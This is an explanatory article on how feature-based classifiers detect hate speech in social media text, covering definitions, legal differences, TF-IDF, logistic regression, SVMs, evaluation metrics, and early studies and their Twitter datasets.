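# Detecting hate speech in social media text with feature-based classifiers

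## What is hate speech, and how does a feature-based classifier detect it?

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Social media users post far more text than moderators can read, so researchers and companies have tried to detect it automatically. From 1997, when the computer scientist Ellen Spertus described a program for recognising hostile messages, until about 2018, most of them built feature-based classifiers. A feature is a measurable property of a post or its author, written as a number, such as how often a certain word occurs or how many characters the post has. The designers choose the features by hand, then use examples that people have labelled to set the weight of each feature in a simple statistical model. Neural networks, which derive their own features from raw text, have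 since overtaken these classifiers in research, but anyone can read the weights of an older model.

### Hate speech and offensive language

Much of the research starts from a definition that the legal scholar John Nockleby wrote for an encyclopedia in 2000. Schmidt and Wiegand's *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* gives it as any communication that disparages a person or group based on a characteristic such as race, gender, religion or sexual orientation. The definition requires both hostility and that the hostility concern a group characteristic. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) treats both conditions as necessary, so a text without a protected target may be abusive but is not hate speech.

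Offensive language is broader and far more common than hate speech. It is rude, profane or insulting but does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. Calling a bus driver an idiot is offensive, but calling him an idiot because of his religion is hate speech. Slurs make the two harder to tell apart because people also use them without hostility to the group. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, give the examples of people quoting rap lyrics and African Americans who use a variant of a racial slur in everyday talk. Researchers have often blurred the distinction. Schmidt and Wiegand use "hate speech" as an umbrella term for many kinds of insulting content, and the first of their three opening examples is a tirade that mentions no group.

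Laws differ widely on which hate speech they prohibit. In the United States, most hate speech is legal. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 for an Asian-American band that wanted to register a reclaimed slur as its trademark, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article on *Matal v. Tam*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matal v. Tam* that speech that demeans people by race, religion or gender "is hateful", but that American law protects the freedom to express it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include gender or sexual orientation. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses a much wider working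 definition, which covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people based on who they are. It also notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

Canadian law sets a higher threshold for hate speech than the research literature does. In 2026 the Parliament of Canada defined hatred as "an emotion of an intense and extreme nature" and provided that a statement does not promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". Prosecutors must also prove that the speaker acted wilfully, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026). Davidson and colleagues count language intended "to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" members of a group, so a post could easily be hate speech in their dataset and lawful in Canada.

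Platforms have their own rules. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads prohibits direct attacks on people over protected characteristics, which include caste and serious disease. Attacks on concepts or institutions mostly fall outside it. Two of its provisions matter a good deal for automatic detection. Meta allows slurs when the speaker clearly intends to condemn them, report them or apply them to himself, and it removes calls to exclude a protected group even if they contain no slur. The rule against calls for exclusion protects ethnic and religious groups but not immigrants as such, whom Meta protects only from the most severe attacks. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 platforms and found that four, including TikTok and WhatsApp, had no strict definition of hate speech.

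Dataset creators define hate speech no more uniformly. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 17% had no definition, 53% used a borrowed one and 30% used one written by their creators. One definition in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) counts the claim that all poor people are stupid as hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) gives the scope of a dataset whose codebook excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets. Rizwan and colleagues found that only 16% of 38 dataset papers had compared their definition with national regulations. These differences carry over into the classifier because it learns from the labels alone, without access to a definition, and so reproduces the labellers' decisions about what counts as hate speech.

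### Why a list of banned words is not enough

The simplest detector is a word filter, which compares each post with a fixed list of terms, but it flags too many posts that aren't hate speech. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, and asked at least three people to judge each tweet. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of their judges. Some of the listed terms were ordinary words such as "bird", and many of the others appeared in swearing, jokes and quotations.

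A word filter also misses a lot of hate speech. Warner and Hirschberg (2012), in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, examined websites that a Jewish organisation had helped them identify as offensive, and found that the anti-Semitic ones rarely contained openly pejorative terms. The sites' writers preferred essays in a scientific tone. In comments that administrators had removed from Yahoo groups, writers had often altered the spelling of offensive words, presumably to get past a filter. A longer word list would catch some of what the filter misses, but would also cause more false alarms. Schmidt and Wiegand conclude that word lists can help a classifier but are usually not enough as its only feature.

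### From posts to numbers

A feature-based classifier replaces the fixed list with weights that it learns from examples. To build one, a team first collects posts. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so a team that labels posts at random spends most of its money on harmless ones. Teams usually search for keywords instead, as Wang and colleagues found in 73 of their 135 datasets. Others collect from particular pages or users. These methods all raise the share of hateful posts, but they also narrow the range of topics and targets in the training data.

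Annotators then read and label the posts. Several people usually judge each post, and the majority decides. The simplest scheme has two labels, hateful and not hateful, while Davidson and colleagues added a third for posts that are offensive but not hateful.

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that the designers consider irrelevant. A program might convert capitals to lower case, replace every web address with one placeholder, and stem the words, which means cutting off their endings so that "deport", "deported" and "deporting" count as one. Normalisation can also remove useful evidence. For example, two spellings of the same racial slur differ only in their ending, but one is much more often hateful than the other. Davidson and colleagues therefore checked that their stemmer did not reduce key terms to the same stem. Capital letters and punctuation also carry information,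 so some designers count them before removing them.

The program then extracts features from the post. The simplest representation is the bag of words, a long list of numbers with one position for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is how many times that word occurs in the post. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of words, so nearly all the numbers for a short post are zero. The list doesn't record word order, so "we must protect you from them" and "we must protect them from you" have the same bag of words.

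N-grams preserve some of the word order. A word n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word, a bigram two, and a trigram three. The first of the two sentences contains the bigram "protect you" and the second "protect them", so a classifier with bigrams can tell them apart. Adding n-grams makes the list of features much longer, however, and most of these features occur only once or twice in the training data. A model can learn little from such rare phrases.

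A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, and using n-grams as features helps a classifier handle irregular spelling. A classifier that uses whole words treats "disgusting" and "disgustin" as two unrelated items. But "disgusting" contains eight three-character runs, or trigrams ("dis", "isg", "sgu" and so on), and "disgustin" contains seven of the same eight, so most of what a trigram-based classifier learns about one spelling also applies to the other.

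Raw counts give too much prominence to words such as "the". Many designers therefore apply a weighting called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in post d, N is the number of posts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of posts that contain t. Suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, "the" occurs in 8,000 of them, and a certain insult occurs in 20. In a post that contains "the" twice and the insult once, "the" gets 2 × log(1.25), or about 0.45, and the insult gets log(500), or about 6.2 (with natural logarithms; software packages add small corrections). Words rarely repeat within a tweet, so a term's weight depends mostly on the second factor, log(N/df(t)). This factor measures only how rare the term is in the collection. A village name that occurs in 20 posts gets the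 same boost as the insult, and the classifier has to learn from the training data which of the two is related to hate.

Designers can add other numbers to the list to represent grammatical relations, sentiment or facts about the author. The model handles them all in the same way.

### Training the model

Logistic regression is the easiest of the common models to follow. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

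z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the features of the post, the w's are their weights, b is the bias, and p is the estimated probability that the post is hateful. When the weighted sum plus the bias is zero, p is 0.5. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. With thousands of features and few hateful posts, this would give huge weights to words that match the labels only by chance, so designers add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights, while an L1 penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those features. Davidson and colleagues used an L1 penalty to reduce the number of features and an L2 penalty in the final model.

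As an invented example, suppose a classifier has only two features, a slur and the name of the group, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The slur has weight +3, the group name has weight +1, and the bias is −2. The classifier flags any post that scores above 0.5.

| Invented post | Slur | Group name | z | p | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur in an attack on the named group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
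| Friendly use of the slur between members of the group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Call to expel the group from the country | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Notice of the group's street festival | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Remark about the weather | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | No |

The classifier wrongly flags the second post, a greeting between friends, and wrongly passes the third, a demand to expel people for their ethnicity. Real classifiers make both kinds of error. The arithmetic is correct, and the weights could well be the best available if most training posts with the slur were hateful and most with only the group's name were not. The demand for expulsion and the festival notice also get the same score, because they have the same values for both features.

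Naive Bayes reaches a similar sum by counting. It compares how often each word occurs in hateful and in harmless training posts, and adds up the evidence:

log [P(hate | post) / P(not | post)] = log [P(hate) / P(not)] + Σ log [P(w | hate) / P(w | not)]

The sum runs over the words w in the post. If 5% of posts are hateful, the first term on the right is log(0.05 / 0.95), about −2.9. A word that is ten times as frequent in hateful posts as in other posts adds 2.3. One such word leaves the total below zero, and two raise it to about 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84 that the post is hateful. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words are independent once the class is known. In reality they are not, so the method wrongly counts two words from one stock phrase as separate pieces of evidence. But the assumption also makes training very fast, because it only requires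 counting.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same weighted sum as logistic regression and looks only at whether it is positive or negative. It differs in how it chooses the weights. If each post is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the model looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between hateful and harmless posts. With yᵢ equal to +1 for a hateful post and −1 for a harmless one, training minimises

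½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first part favours a wide margin, and the second penalises only posts that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Schmidt and Wiegand found that SVMs were the most common choice in the field, but they found no comparative study that settled which method works best. Davidson and colleagues compared several methods on their own dataset of tweets. Logistic regression and the linear SVM did significantly better than naive Bayes and two kinds of decision-tree model, and they chose logistic regression because it produces probabilities that they could examine. The choice among logistic regression, the linear SVM and naive Bayes probably matters less than the choice of features, since all three add up evidence one feature at a time. A slur contributes the same amount whoever writes it and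 whatever surrounds it, unless the designers supply another feature that captures the difference.

### Cross-validation and the threshold

A model can do very well on the posts it was trained on just by fitting their peculiarities, so its designers need to test it on others. Holding back a test set leaves fewer of the scarce hateful examples for training, and cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, the designers split the labelled posts into five parts, or folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. The reported score is the average. Davidson and colleagues used five folds, and Warner and Hirschberg used ten.

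Designers also use these scores to choose between models and settings. When they compare many options, the best score will be partly due to luck, so a fair final test needs posts that were not used to make those choices. Researchers have not always been strict about this. Davidson and colleagues held out 10% of their sample for evaluation, but then trained the final model on the entire dataset and used it to label those same tweets. Their article does not make clear which predictions its published scores are based on.

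The last step is to set the threshold above which the system flags a post. A threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. Lowering it catches more hateful posts but raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on what happens to flagged posts. A platform that deletes them automatically has reason to set the threshold higher than one that sends them to a human reviewer. No threshold corrects all the errors of the invented classifier above. At 0.25 it catches the call for expulsion, but it also flags the street festival and still flags the two friends.

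### Measuring success

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1, their harmonic mean, combines them into one number that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 60 posts and is right about 30 of them. Its precision is 30/60, or 0.50, its recall is 30/50, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.55. It makes 50 mistakes: 30 false alarms and 20 misses. It therefore classifies 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A program that flags nothing has the same accuracy, because its only mistakes are the 50 hateful posts it misses.

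Class imbalance makes accuracy close to useless for evaluating hate speech classifiers. Warner and Hirschberg calculated that always answering "not anti-Semitic" would be right for 91% of their paragraphs. One of their classifiers had an accuracy of 94% but an F1 of 0.00, because it did not find any anti-Semitic paragraphs.

Researchers often average the F1 scores of the classes. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, whether it is rare or common. In the invented example, the harmless class has an F1 of 0.97, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.76, while the program that flags nothing gets 0.49. Averages that weight each class by its size are much higher because most of the posts are harmless. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best model, but its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51.

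Precision also depends on how common hate speech is in the test data. Suppose we run the invented classifier on a stream of posts in which only 5 in 1,000 are hateful, and it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags about 3% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 posts, it will flag 3 hateful ones and about 31 harmless ones. Its recall is still 60%, but its precision has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

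## How were the first classifiers for web pages and tweets built?

### Smokey and hostile email

The earliest of these programs, described by Spertus (1997) in *Smokey*, was designed to detect flames rather than hate speech. "Flames" was what internet users then called abusive and insulting messages. Spertus wrote the program at Microsoft Research, and according to Garfinkel's article, also called *Smokey*, it was meant to let people set hostile email aside to read later or never.

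To find enough flames, Spertus asked the people who ran three political websites for the messages that visitors had sent them. NewtWatch criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, The Right Side of the Web was a conservative site, and Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting was a media watch group. Four Microsoft employees, two men and two women, rated each of the 1,222 messages as "flame", "maybe" or "okay". Spertus counted a message as a flame if at least three employees rated it one, and 7.5% of the messages qualified.

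Swear words did not reliably identify flames. Only 12% of the flames contained obscene language, and more than a third of the messages that contained it were not flames. Some of these insulted a person whom both the writer and the reader disliked. An obscene remark about Gingrich is a flame when sent to The Right Side of the Web but a friendly message when sent to NewtWatch, so Smokey needed a separate list of "villains" for each site.

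The program first ran each message through a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and then applied 47 rules to every sentence. Nearly every rule gave a 1 if the sentence matched and a 0 if it did not, and each rule's total for the whole message became a feature. Spertus wrote the rules from her observations of how people insult and thank each other. This table lists some of the rules, with the share of matching sentences that came from flames. For comparison, flames made up about 7% of all messages.

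| Rule | Example | Matching sentences | Share from flames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting word near "you" | "You Sick idiotic liberals!" | 19 | 74% |
| "You" plus a noun phrase | "you bozos" | 30 | 53% |
| "You guys" | "you guys" | 38 | 21% |
| Short command | "Get used to it!" | 159 | 14% |
| Thanks, with no obscene word | "Thanks for this service." | 266 | 2% |
| Command to keep something up | "Keep up the good work." | 112 | 1% |

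Commands did worse than Spertus had expected, partly because of the parser. It classified "Cool page" as an instruction to cool a page.

The rules for praise and politeness kept the classifier from flagging friendly messages, and Spertus also used some of them to prepare the training data. Her final classifier was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a program called C4.5 builds from labelled examples. Such programs do badly when one class is much more common than the other, and harmless messages outnumbered flames by ten to one. She therefore assumed that any message matching one of ten friendly rules was harmless and removed it. This reduced the ratio to 4.5 to one but also removed 10 of the 58 flames in the training set.

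On 460 new messages, Smokey caught 18 of the 28 flames (64%) and passed 422 of the 432 harmless messages (98%). The other ten harmless messages were false alarms, so its precision was also 64%. That is a respectable result for 1997, but these figures exclude the messages on which the raters disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Spertus also tried linear regression on the same features. It did very well on a reserved part of the 720 training messages, but it caught only 39% of the flames in the new messages. She explained that she had adjusted the features to fit those 720 messages, adding by hand any insulting adjective in them that the program had missed. Cross-validation does not protect against this, because the designer has already read the messages in every fold.

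Many of the flames that Smokey missed were sarcastic. One visitor thanked NewtWatch "for recognizing the power of Newt" and urged it to keep up the good work. Another flame, which included the phrase "candy-brained cow clump", matched no rule because its insults were too original to be listed in advance.

### Racist web pages

Writing rules by hand is slow, and the rules go out of date as language and targets change. In *Classifying racist texts using a support vector machine*, Greevy and Smeaton (2004) took their features from the training data instead. They worked on PRINCIP, a project to detect racist web pages, whose team had collected a corpus of 3 million words.

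They argued that this task differs from sorting news stories by topic. A sports report contains sports words, but a racist page and a page that opposes racism can have the same subject, so the classifier has to detect the author's attitude. They compared two representations, the bag of words and bigrams, and trained a support vector machine on each. Their training sets ranged from 200 to 800 pages, each with equal numbers of racist and other pages.

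With 800 training pages, the bag of words reached a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 87%. Bigrams gave higher precision but lower recall, as one would expect, since a pair of words is usually stronger evidence than either word alone but occurs on fewer pages. With 600 training pages, the classifier found 75% of the racist pages using bigrams and 87% using single words. Overall accuracy was slightly better with single words. Greevy and Smeaton did not test the two together, but later researchers did.

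Half of the test pages were racist, and the precision figure depends heavily on this. If only one page in 100 were racist, the same error rates would give a precision of 11%, so a filter for the open web would need a far lower false alarm rate. The experiment does show that word counts can separate the racist pages in this collection from the rest.

### A weighted dictionary of insults

In *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification* (2010), Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues combined a hand-made lexicon with statistical training. They aimed to detect offensive language in a broad sense, from taunts and crude expressions to racism. They collected about 2,700 insulting or abusive words and phrases and gave each a weight from 1 to 5 according to how strongly it suggested a flame. They then adjusted the weights to fit the training data. Some entries had gaps that any word or short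 phrase could fill, so one entry could match an idiom regardless of whom it targeted. The program also matched verbs and nouns with different endings.

The classifier had three levels:

1. A version of naive Bayes selected the most useful 1,700 or so of 15,636 word features.
2. A second naive Bayes model used the selected words to estimate the probability that the message was a flame.
3. A final classifier, a hybrid of naive Bayes and a table of rules, combined this estimate with the dictionary. Its features included the number of matches at each of the five weights, the highest weight in the message and the average weight.

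The third level could distinguish a message with one mild insult from one with several severe insults, even if those insults were rare in the training data. A classifier that uses only a bag of words cannot do this, because it has to learn about each insult separately.

Razavi and colleagues trained and tested the system on 1,525 texts, of which 32% were flames. Most were messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and the rest were sentences a company's customers had typed into an interactive service. Labeling every text "okay" would have given 68% accuracy. In ten-fold cross-validation, accuracy was 84% after the first level, 91% after the second and 97% after the third. The final system missed 33 of the 487 flames and wrongly flagged 16 other texts.

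There are reasons to be careful with these very high scores. The first level chose its words from the entire dataset, including the parts later used for testing. Razavi and colleagues recognised this problem and also tested the system on a separate sample. Accuracy was again 97%, but that sample contained only 36 flames. The third level added the dictionary and changed the type of classifier at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the last six points came from the dictionary.

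The system's output also matched the labels more often than human judges of the Usenet messages had agreed with each other (92% on average). Razavi and colleagues took this as a sign that the system adapts well to its training data. It may, but the result also means that the system closely reproduced one set of judgements, which other judges might not share. Such a dictionary is also hard for others to rebuild. Schmidt and Wiegand remark that researchers have said little about how they made their specially compiled word lists or the theory behind them.

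### Anti-Semitic paragraphs

Warner and Hirschberg were the first of these researchers to build a classifier around a definition of hate speech. They reasoned that hatred of each group draws on its own stereotypes. Anti-Semitic writers often mention money, banking and the media, while writers hostile to Hispanic people mention border crossing. Warner and Hirschberg concluded that each kind of hatred needs its own model, and began with anti-Semitism.

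They searched the offensive websites they had collected and took every paragraph that contained one of nine words related to Judaism and Israel, such as "jewish", "rabbi" and "holocaust", which gave about 9,000 paragraphs. They removed those longer than 64 words or without a complete sentence, and three annotators labelled 1,000 paragraphs. The annotators' agreement on the basic question of whether a paragraph was anti-Semitic was moderate at best, at 0.63 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

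Because of this selection, harmless paragraphs mentioned Jews and Israel just as the hateful ones did, so a classifier had to use the words around the group's name. Warner and Hirschberg compared the problem to word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to money or a river. In their version, a word has an anti-Semitic sense and an ordinary one, and the words around it help to show which is meant. They borrowed the method from David Yarowsky, who had used it in 1994 to restore missing accents in Spanish and French texts.

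The program generated features from templates, which are patterns centred on one word. Some templates recorded only the word itself, and others added its neighbours up to two positions away, their parts of speech, or their clusters (groups of words that occur in similar surroundings). Another template covered words within ten positions of each other, and another paired a word with the other labels that annotators had given the paragraph, such as "anti-Muslim". A working filter could not use those labels, because nobody would have labelled the new paragraphs.

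Each feature then received a weight called its log-odds:

log-odds(f) = log [n₊(f) / n₋(f)]

Here n₊(f) is the number of times feature f occurs in anti-Semitic paragraphs, and n₋(f) is its count in the others. A word that occurs 30 times in anti-Semitic paragraphs and 5 times in the rest gets log(6), or about 1.8. A negative value is evidence that a paragraph is harmless. The method discards any feature that occurs in only one of the two classes, since its ratio would be zero or undefined. This removes phrases that occur only in anti-Semitic paragraphs, which might have been strong evidence.

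This left 4,379 features. Warner and Hirschberg then removed those with log-odds between −1.5 and +1.5. With natural logarithms, this means a feature had to be about 4.5 times as frequent in one class as in the other to be kept. They chose this threshold from the 40 they tried because it gave the best F1. They then trained a linear support vector machine on the remaining 3,537 features.

The strongest evidence of anti-Semitism was a grammatical pattern in which a word such as "the" or "a" is followed by "jewish" and then a noun. This fits the researchers' view that needlessly labelling a person as a member of a group is often a way to invoke a stereotype. The strongest single word was "television", with log-odds of 2.28. The word isn't hateful, but it scored highly because the collection contained many conspiracy theories in which television played a prominent part. Because the weight reflects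 these particular websites, the word would also count as evidence of anti-Semitism in a history of Jewish comedians on American television.

Warner and Hirschberg tested three sets of features: all 3,537, the 272 single words, and only the 13 single words that counted towards anti-Semitism. They tested each set with two versions of the labels, the annotators' majority vote and a "gold corpus" in which one of the two researchers had corrected apparent mistakes.

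| Labels | Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All features | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Majority vote | Single words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Majority vote | Positive single words | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Corrected | All features (3,537) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Corrected | Single words (272) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Corrected | Positive single words (13) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

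With the corrected labels, the smallest feature set did best, reaching 94% accuracy, compared with 91% for flagging nothing. It found about 54 of roughly 90 anti-Semitic paragraphs and raised about 25 false alarms. It detected about eight more paragraphs than the set of 272 single words, too few to prove much, but its lead over the full feature set was considerable.

Thousands of additional features made the classifier worse, partly because there were only about 90 anti-Semitic paragraphs, so most two-word and three-word patterns were too rare for their weights to be reliable. Warner and Hirschberg also observed that the training was sensitive to features that should cancel each other out.

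The log-odds formula probably also contributed. It compares raw counts, and there were ten harmless paragraphs for every anti-Semitic one. A word that is equally common in both kinds of paragraph therefore gets log(1/10), or −2.3, and easily passes the threshold as evidence of harmlessness. This would explain why only 13 of the 272 single words were positive. Most of the added features counted against flagging a paragraph, which would also explain why recall in the table falls from 0.60 to 0.36 as the feature set grows, while precision hardly changes.

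Correcting the labels made an even bigger difference, raising F1 from 0.12 to 0.63 with the same type of features. Warner and Hirschberg had found that annotators often missed cases they later considered clear, and the published error rates imply that the corrections raised the number of anti-Semitic paragraphs from about 60 to about 90. Before the corrections, around a third of the anti-Semitic paragraphs, and all the words in them, therefore counted as harmless. If a third of the hateful occurrences of the word with 30 hateful and 5 harmless ones are counted as harmless, the counts become 20 and 15, the log-odds fall from 1.8 to 0.3, and the word drops out of the classifier.

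Some of the improvement may instead have come from the labels becoming easier to learn. The corrections changed the test labels as well as the training labels, and one person's decisions are likely to be more consistent than the votes of three.

Measured against the corrected labels, two of the annotators had a precision of 0.59, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.63, the same F1 as the best classifier. Warner and Hirschberg treated the human score as an upper limit on what a classifier could achieve. But the classifier had learned from the corrected labels and the annotators had worked without them, so the equal F1 scores do not show that a classifier using 13 words can replace a careful reader.

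The individual errors confirm this. The classifier flagged the question "What do knowledgeable jews say?", which Warner and Hirschberg attributed to overfitting because the training data had too few harmless paragraphs with the word "jews". It missed a paragraph that accused Zionists and their friends in the film industry of inventing the number of Holocaust victims, although all three annotators recognised it. The clues were the needless reference to the film industry and the quotation marks that cast doubt on the number. Warner and Hirschberg suggested that deeper grammatical analysis might improve recall, and later researchers tried this with typed dependencies, which are labelled grammatical relations between words.

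### Racist tweets

In *Locate the Hate*, a two-page paper on racism against Black people on Twitter, Kwok and Wang (2013) used the account that a tweet came from as a guide to its label, which took less work than labelling 1,000 paragraphs three times over. According to Hasanuzzaman, Dias and Way (2017), in *Demographic Word Embeddings for Racism Detection on Twitter*, the racist tweets came from accounts whose owners described themselves as racist, or which reputable news organisations had identified as racist in reports about hostility to Barack Obama.

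The method can supply many examples quickly, but it labels whole accounts rather than individual tweets. People with racist accounts also tweet about football and the weather, and unless somebody removes those tweets, the classifier learns to treat the words in them as signs of racism. It may also learn the favourite subjects of a few accounts. If many of them attacked Obama, his name could become evidence of racism, just as "television" became evidence of anti-Semitism.

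Kwok and Wang used a naive Bayes classifier with single words as features. Its average accuracy was 76%. That is well above guessing if half the tweets in the test were racist, but on an ordinary stream of tweets, few of which are racist, a program that never flagged anything would have higher accuracy.

Later researchers have often quoted the paper's finding that offensive words were the reason for 86% of the decisions to categorise a tweet as racist. This figure is a share of the tweets in the racist category, not an error rate or the share of tweets with offensive words that are racist. That last share could be very low, since people swear on Twitter about almost everything. But if most of a classifier's racist examples contain offensive words, it will give those words high weights and also flag them in quarrels about football.

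## How were the Twitter training sets collected and labelled?

### Why researchers searched by keyword

Kwok and Wang found racist tweets by picking racist accounts. Researchers who wanted people to judge every tweet separately had a harder task, because hateful tweets are very rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers read each sampled tweet. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's rules at the time. For the English sample of 45,000 tweets, the readers made 135,000 judgements and found 114 hateful tweets.

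Other estimates vary with the definition and the place, but all are low. *HateDay* (2024) gives an average of 0.7% for the same day, including attacks on political groups. *NaijaHate* (2024) gives 0.16% for a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets.

If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a team would have to read about 345,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, concluded that researchers had to target tweets that were already likely to be hateful. Researchers usually did this by searching for keywords. But if every tweet in a corpus contains a keyword, the classifier gets no examples of hate speech without one, and testing it on other tweets from the same corpus cannot show whether it detects such speech.

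### Seventeen search terms

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched manually for common slurs and other terms about minorities. They noted which words, topics and users appeared often in hateful tweets, then collected tweets through Twitter's search service using 17 terms. Most of these were phrases from political arguments, such as "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "race card" and "notallmen", and only a few were insults. Another was "MKR", the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose viewers often posted sexist remarks about the female contestants.

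The search returned 136,052 tweets over two months. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them, 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. They do not explain how they chose the tweets to label. They left the classes unbalanced to keep the corpus realistic, but 32% of it is hateful, about a hundred times the share that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter as a whole.

Searching for topics rather than slurs had the benefit of also bringing in harmless tweets with the same vocabulary. For example, "Muslims" is among the most frequent words in the racist tweets, but also occurs in a tweet that argues against banning Muslims from entering a country. The drawback was a narrow range of subjects. Klubička and Fernández found that about 13.6% of the sexist tweets mention the cooking show, and that most of the racist ones attack Islam and come from a single user.

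Waseem and Hovy wrote eleven criteria for labelling. They based some on critical race theory, a body of scholarship about how laws and institutions sustain racism. Their starting point was a list by Peggy McIntosh of advantages that white people enjoy, such as being safe and being heard, which they turned around to describe how people deny these things to minorities. They attribute the rest to common sense. A tweet counts as offensive if it:

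1. contains a sexist or racial slur;
2. attacks a minority;
3. tries to silence a minority;
4. criticises a minority without a well-founded argument;
5. promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it;
6. criticises a minority with a straw man argument;
7. blatantly misrepresents the truth or spreads unfounded claims about a minority;
8. supports a problematic hashtag, such as one calling for a ban on Islam;
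9. stereotypes a minority negatively;
10. defends xenophobia or sexism;
11. is ambiguous, concerns one of these subjects and comes from a user with an offensive screen name.

The list covers much more than slurs, but it is hard to apply consistently. The first criterion counts every slur, regardless of who uses it or why. The fourth and sixth require the labeller to judge the quality of an argument. The eleventh depends on the user's screen name, which a classifier reading only the tweet will not see. Retweets, in which a user repeats someone else's tweet, cause another problem. About 30% of the hateful tweets contain the marker "RT", according to Klubička and Fernández, and tweets that quoted a hateful tweet to challenge it were labelled hateful too.

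Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, then asked an outside annotator, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, to review their labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but a person who reviews existing labels is probably more likely to agree with them than one who starts from scratch. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither". For example, she saw no sexism in "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", which Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist. She also disagreed with them about a tweet telling a contestant named Kat that the others had fought hard too. Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, while the reviewer read it as a comment on the contestants' hard work. When there was too little context to be sure, Waseem and Hovy often chose the sexist label.

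ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Lingo*, searched the corpus for tweets that met their own definition of hate speech. They kept 1,651, and classified all of them as attacks on religion and none as attacks on gender.

### Hatebase and the crowd

Davidson and colleagues took their search terms from Hatebase instead of choosing them by hand. Their search found 33,458 Twitter users. They downloaded these users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term. The sample therefore includes a lot of everyday conversation.

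Davidson and colleagues hired workers through CrowdFlower, a website where people did small tasks for pay, to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They told the workers to consider the context and warned that no word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hateful. This warning is the reverse of Waseem and Hovy's first criterion. They left out tweets without a majority label, leaving a corpus of 24,802 tweets.

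| Label | Chosen by at least two-thirds of workers | Chosen by all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

The 5% in the first row measures how imprecise Hatebase is as a search tool. The workers were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority considered hateful, compared with about 70% of the others. This disagreement over hate speech has little effect on CrowdFlower's overall agreement score of 92% because so few of the tweets were hateful.

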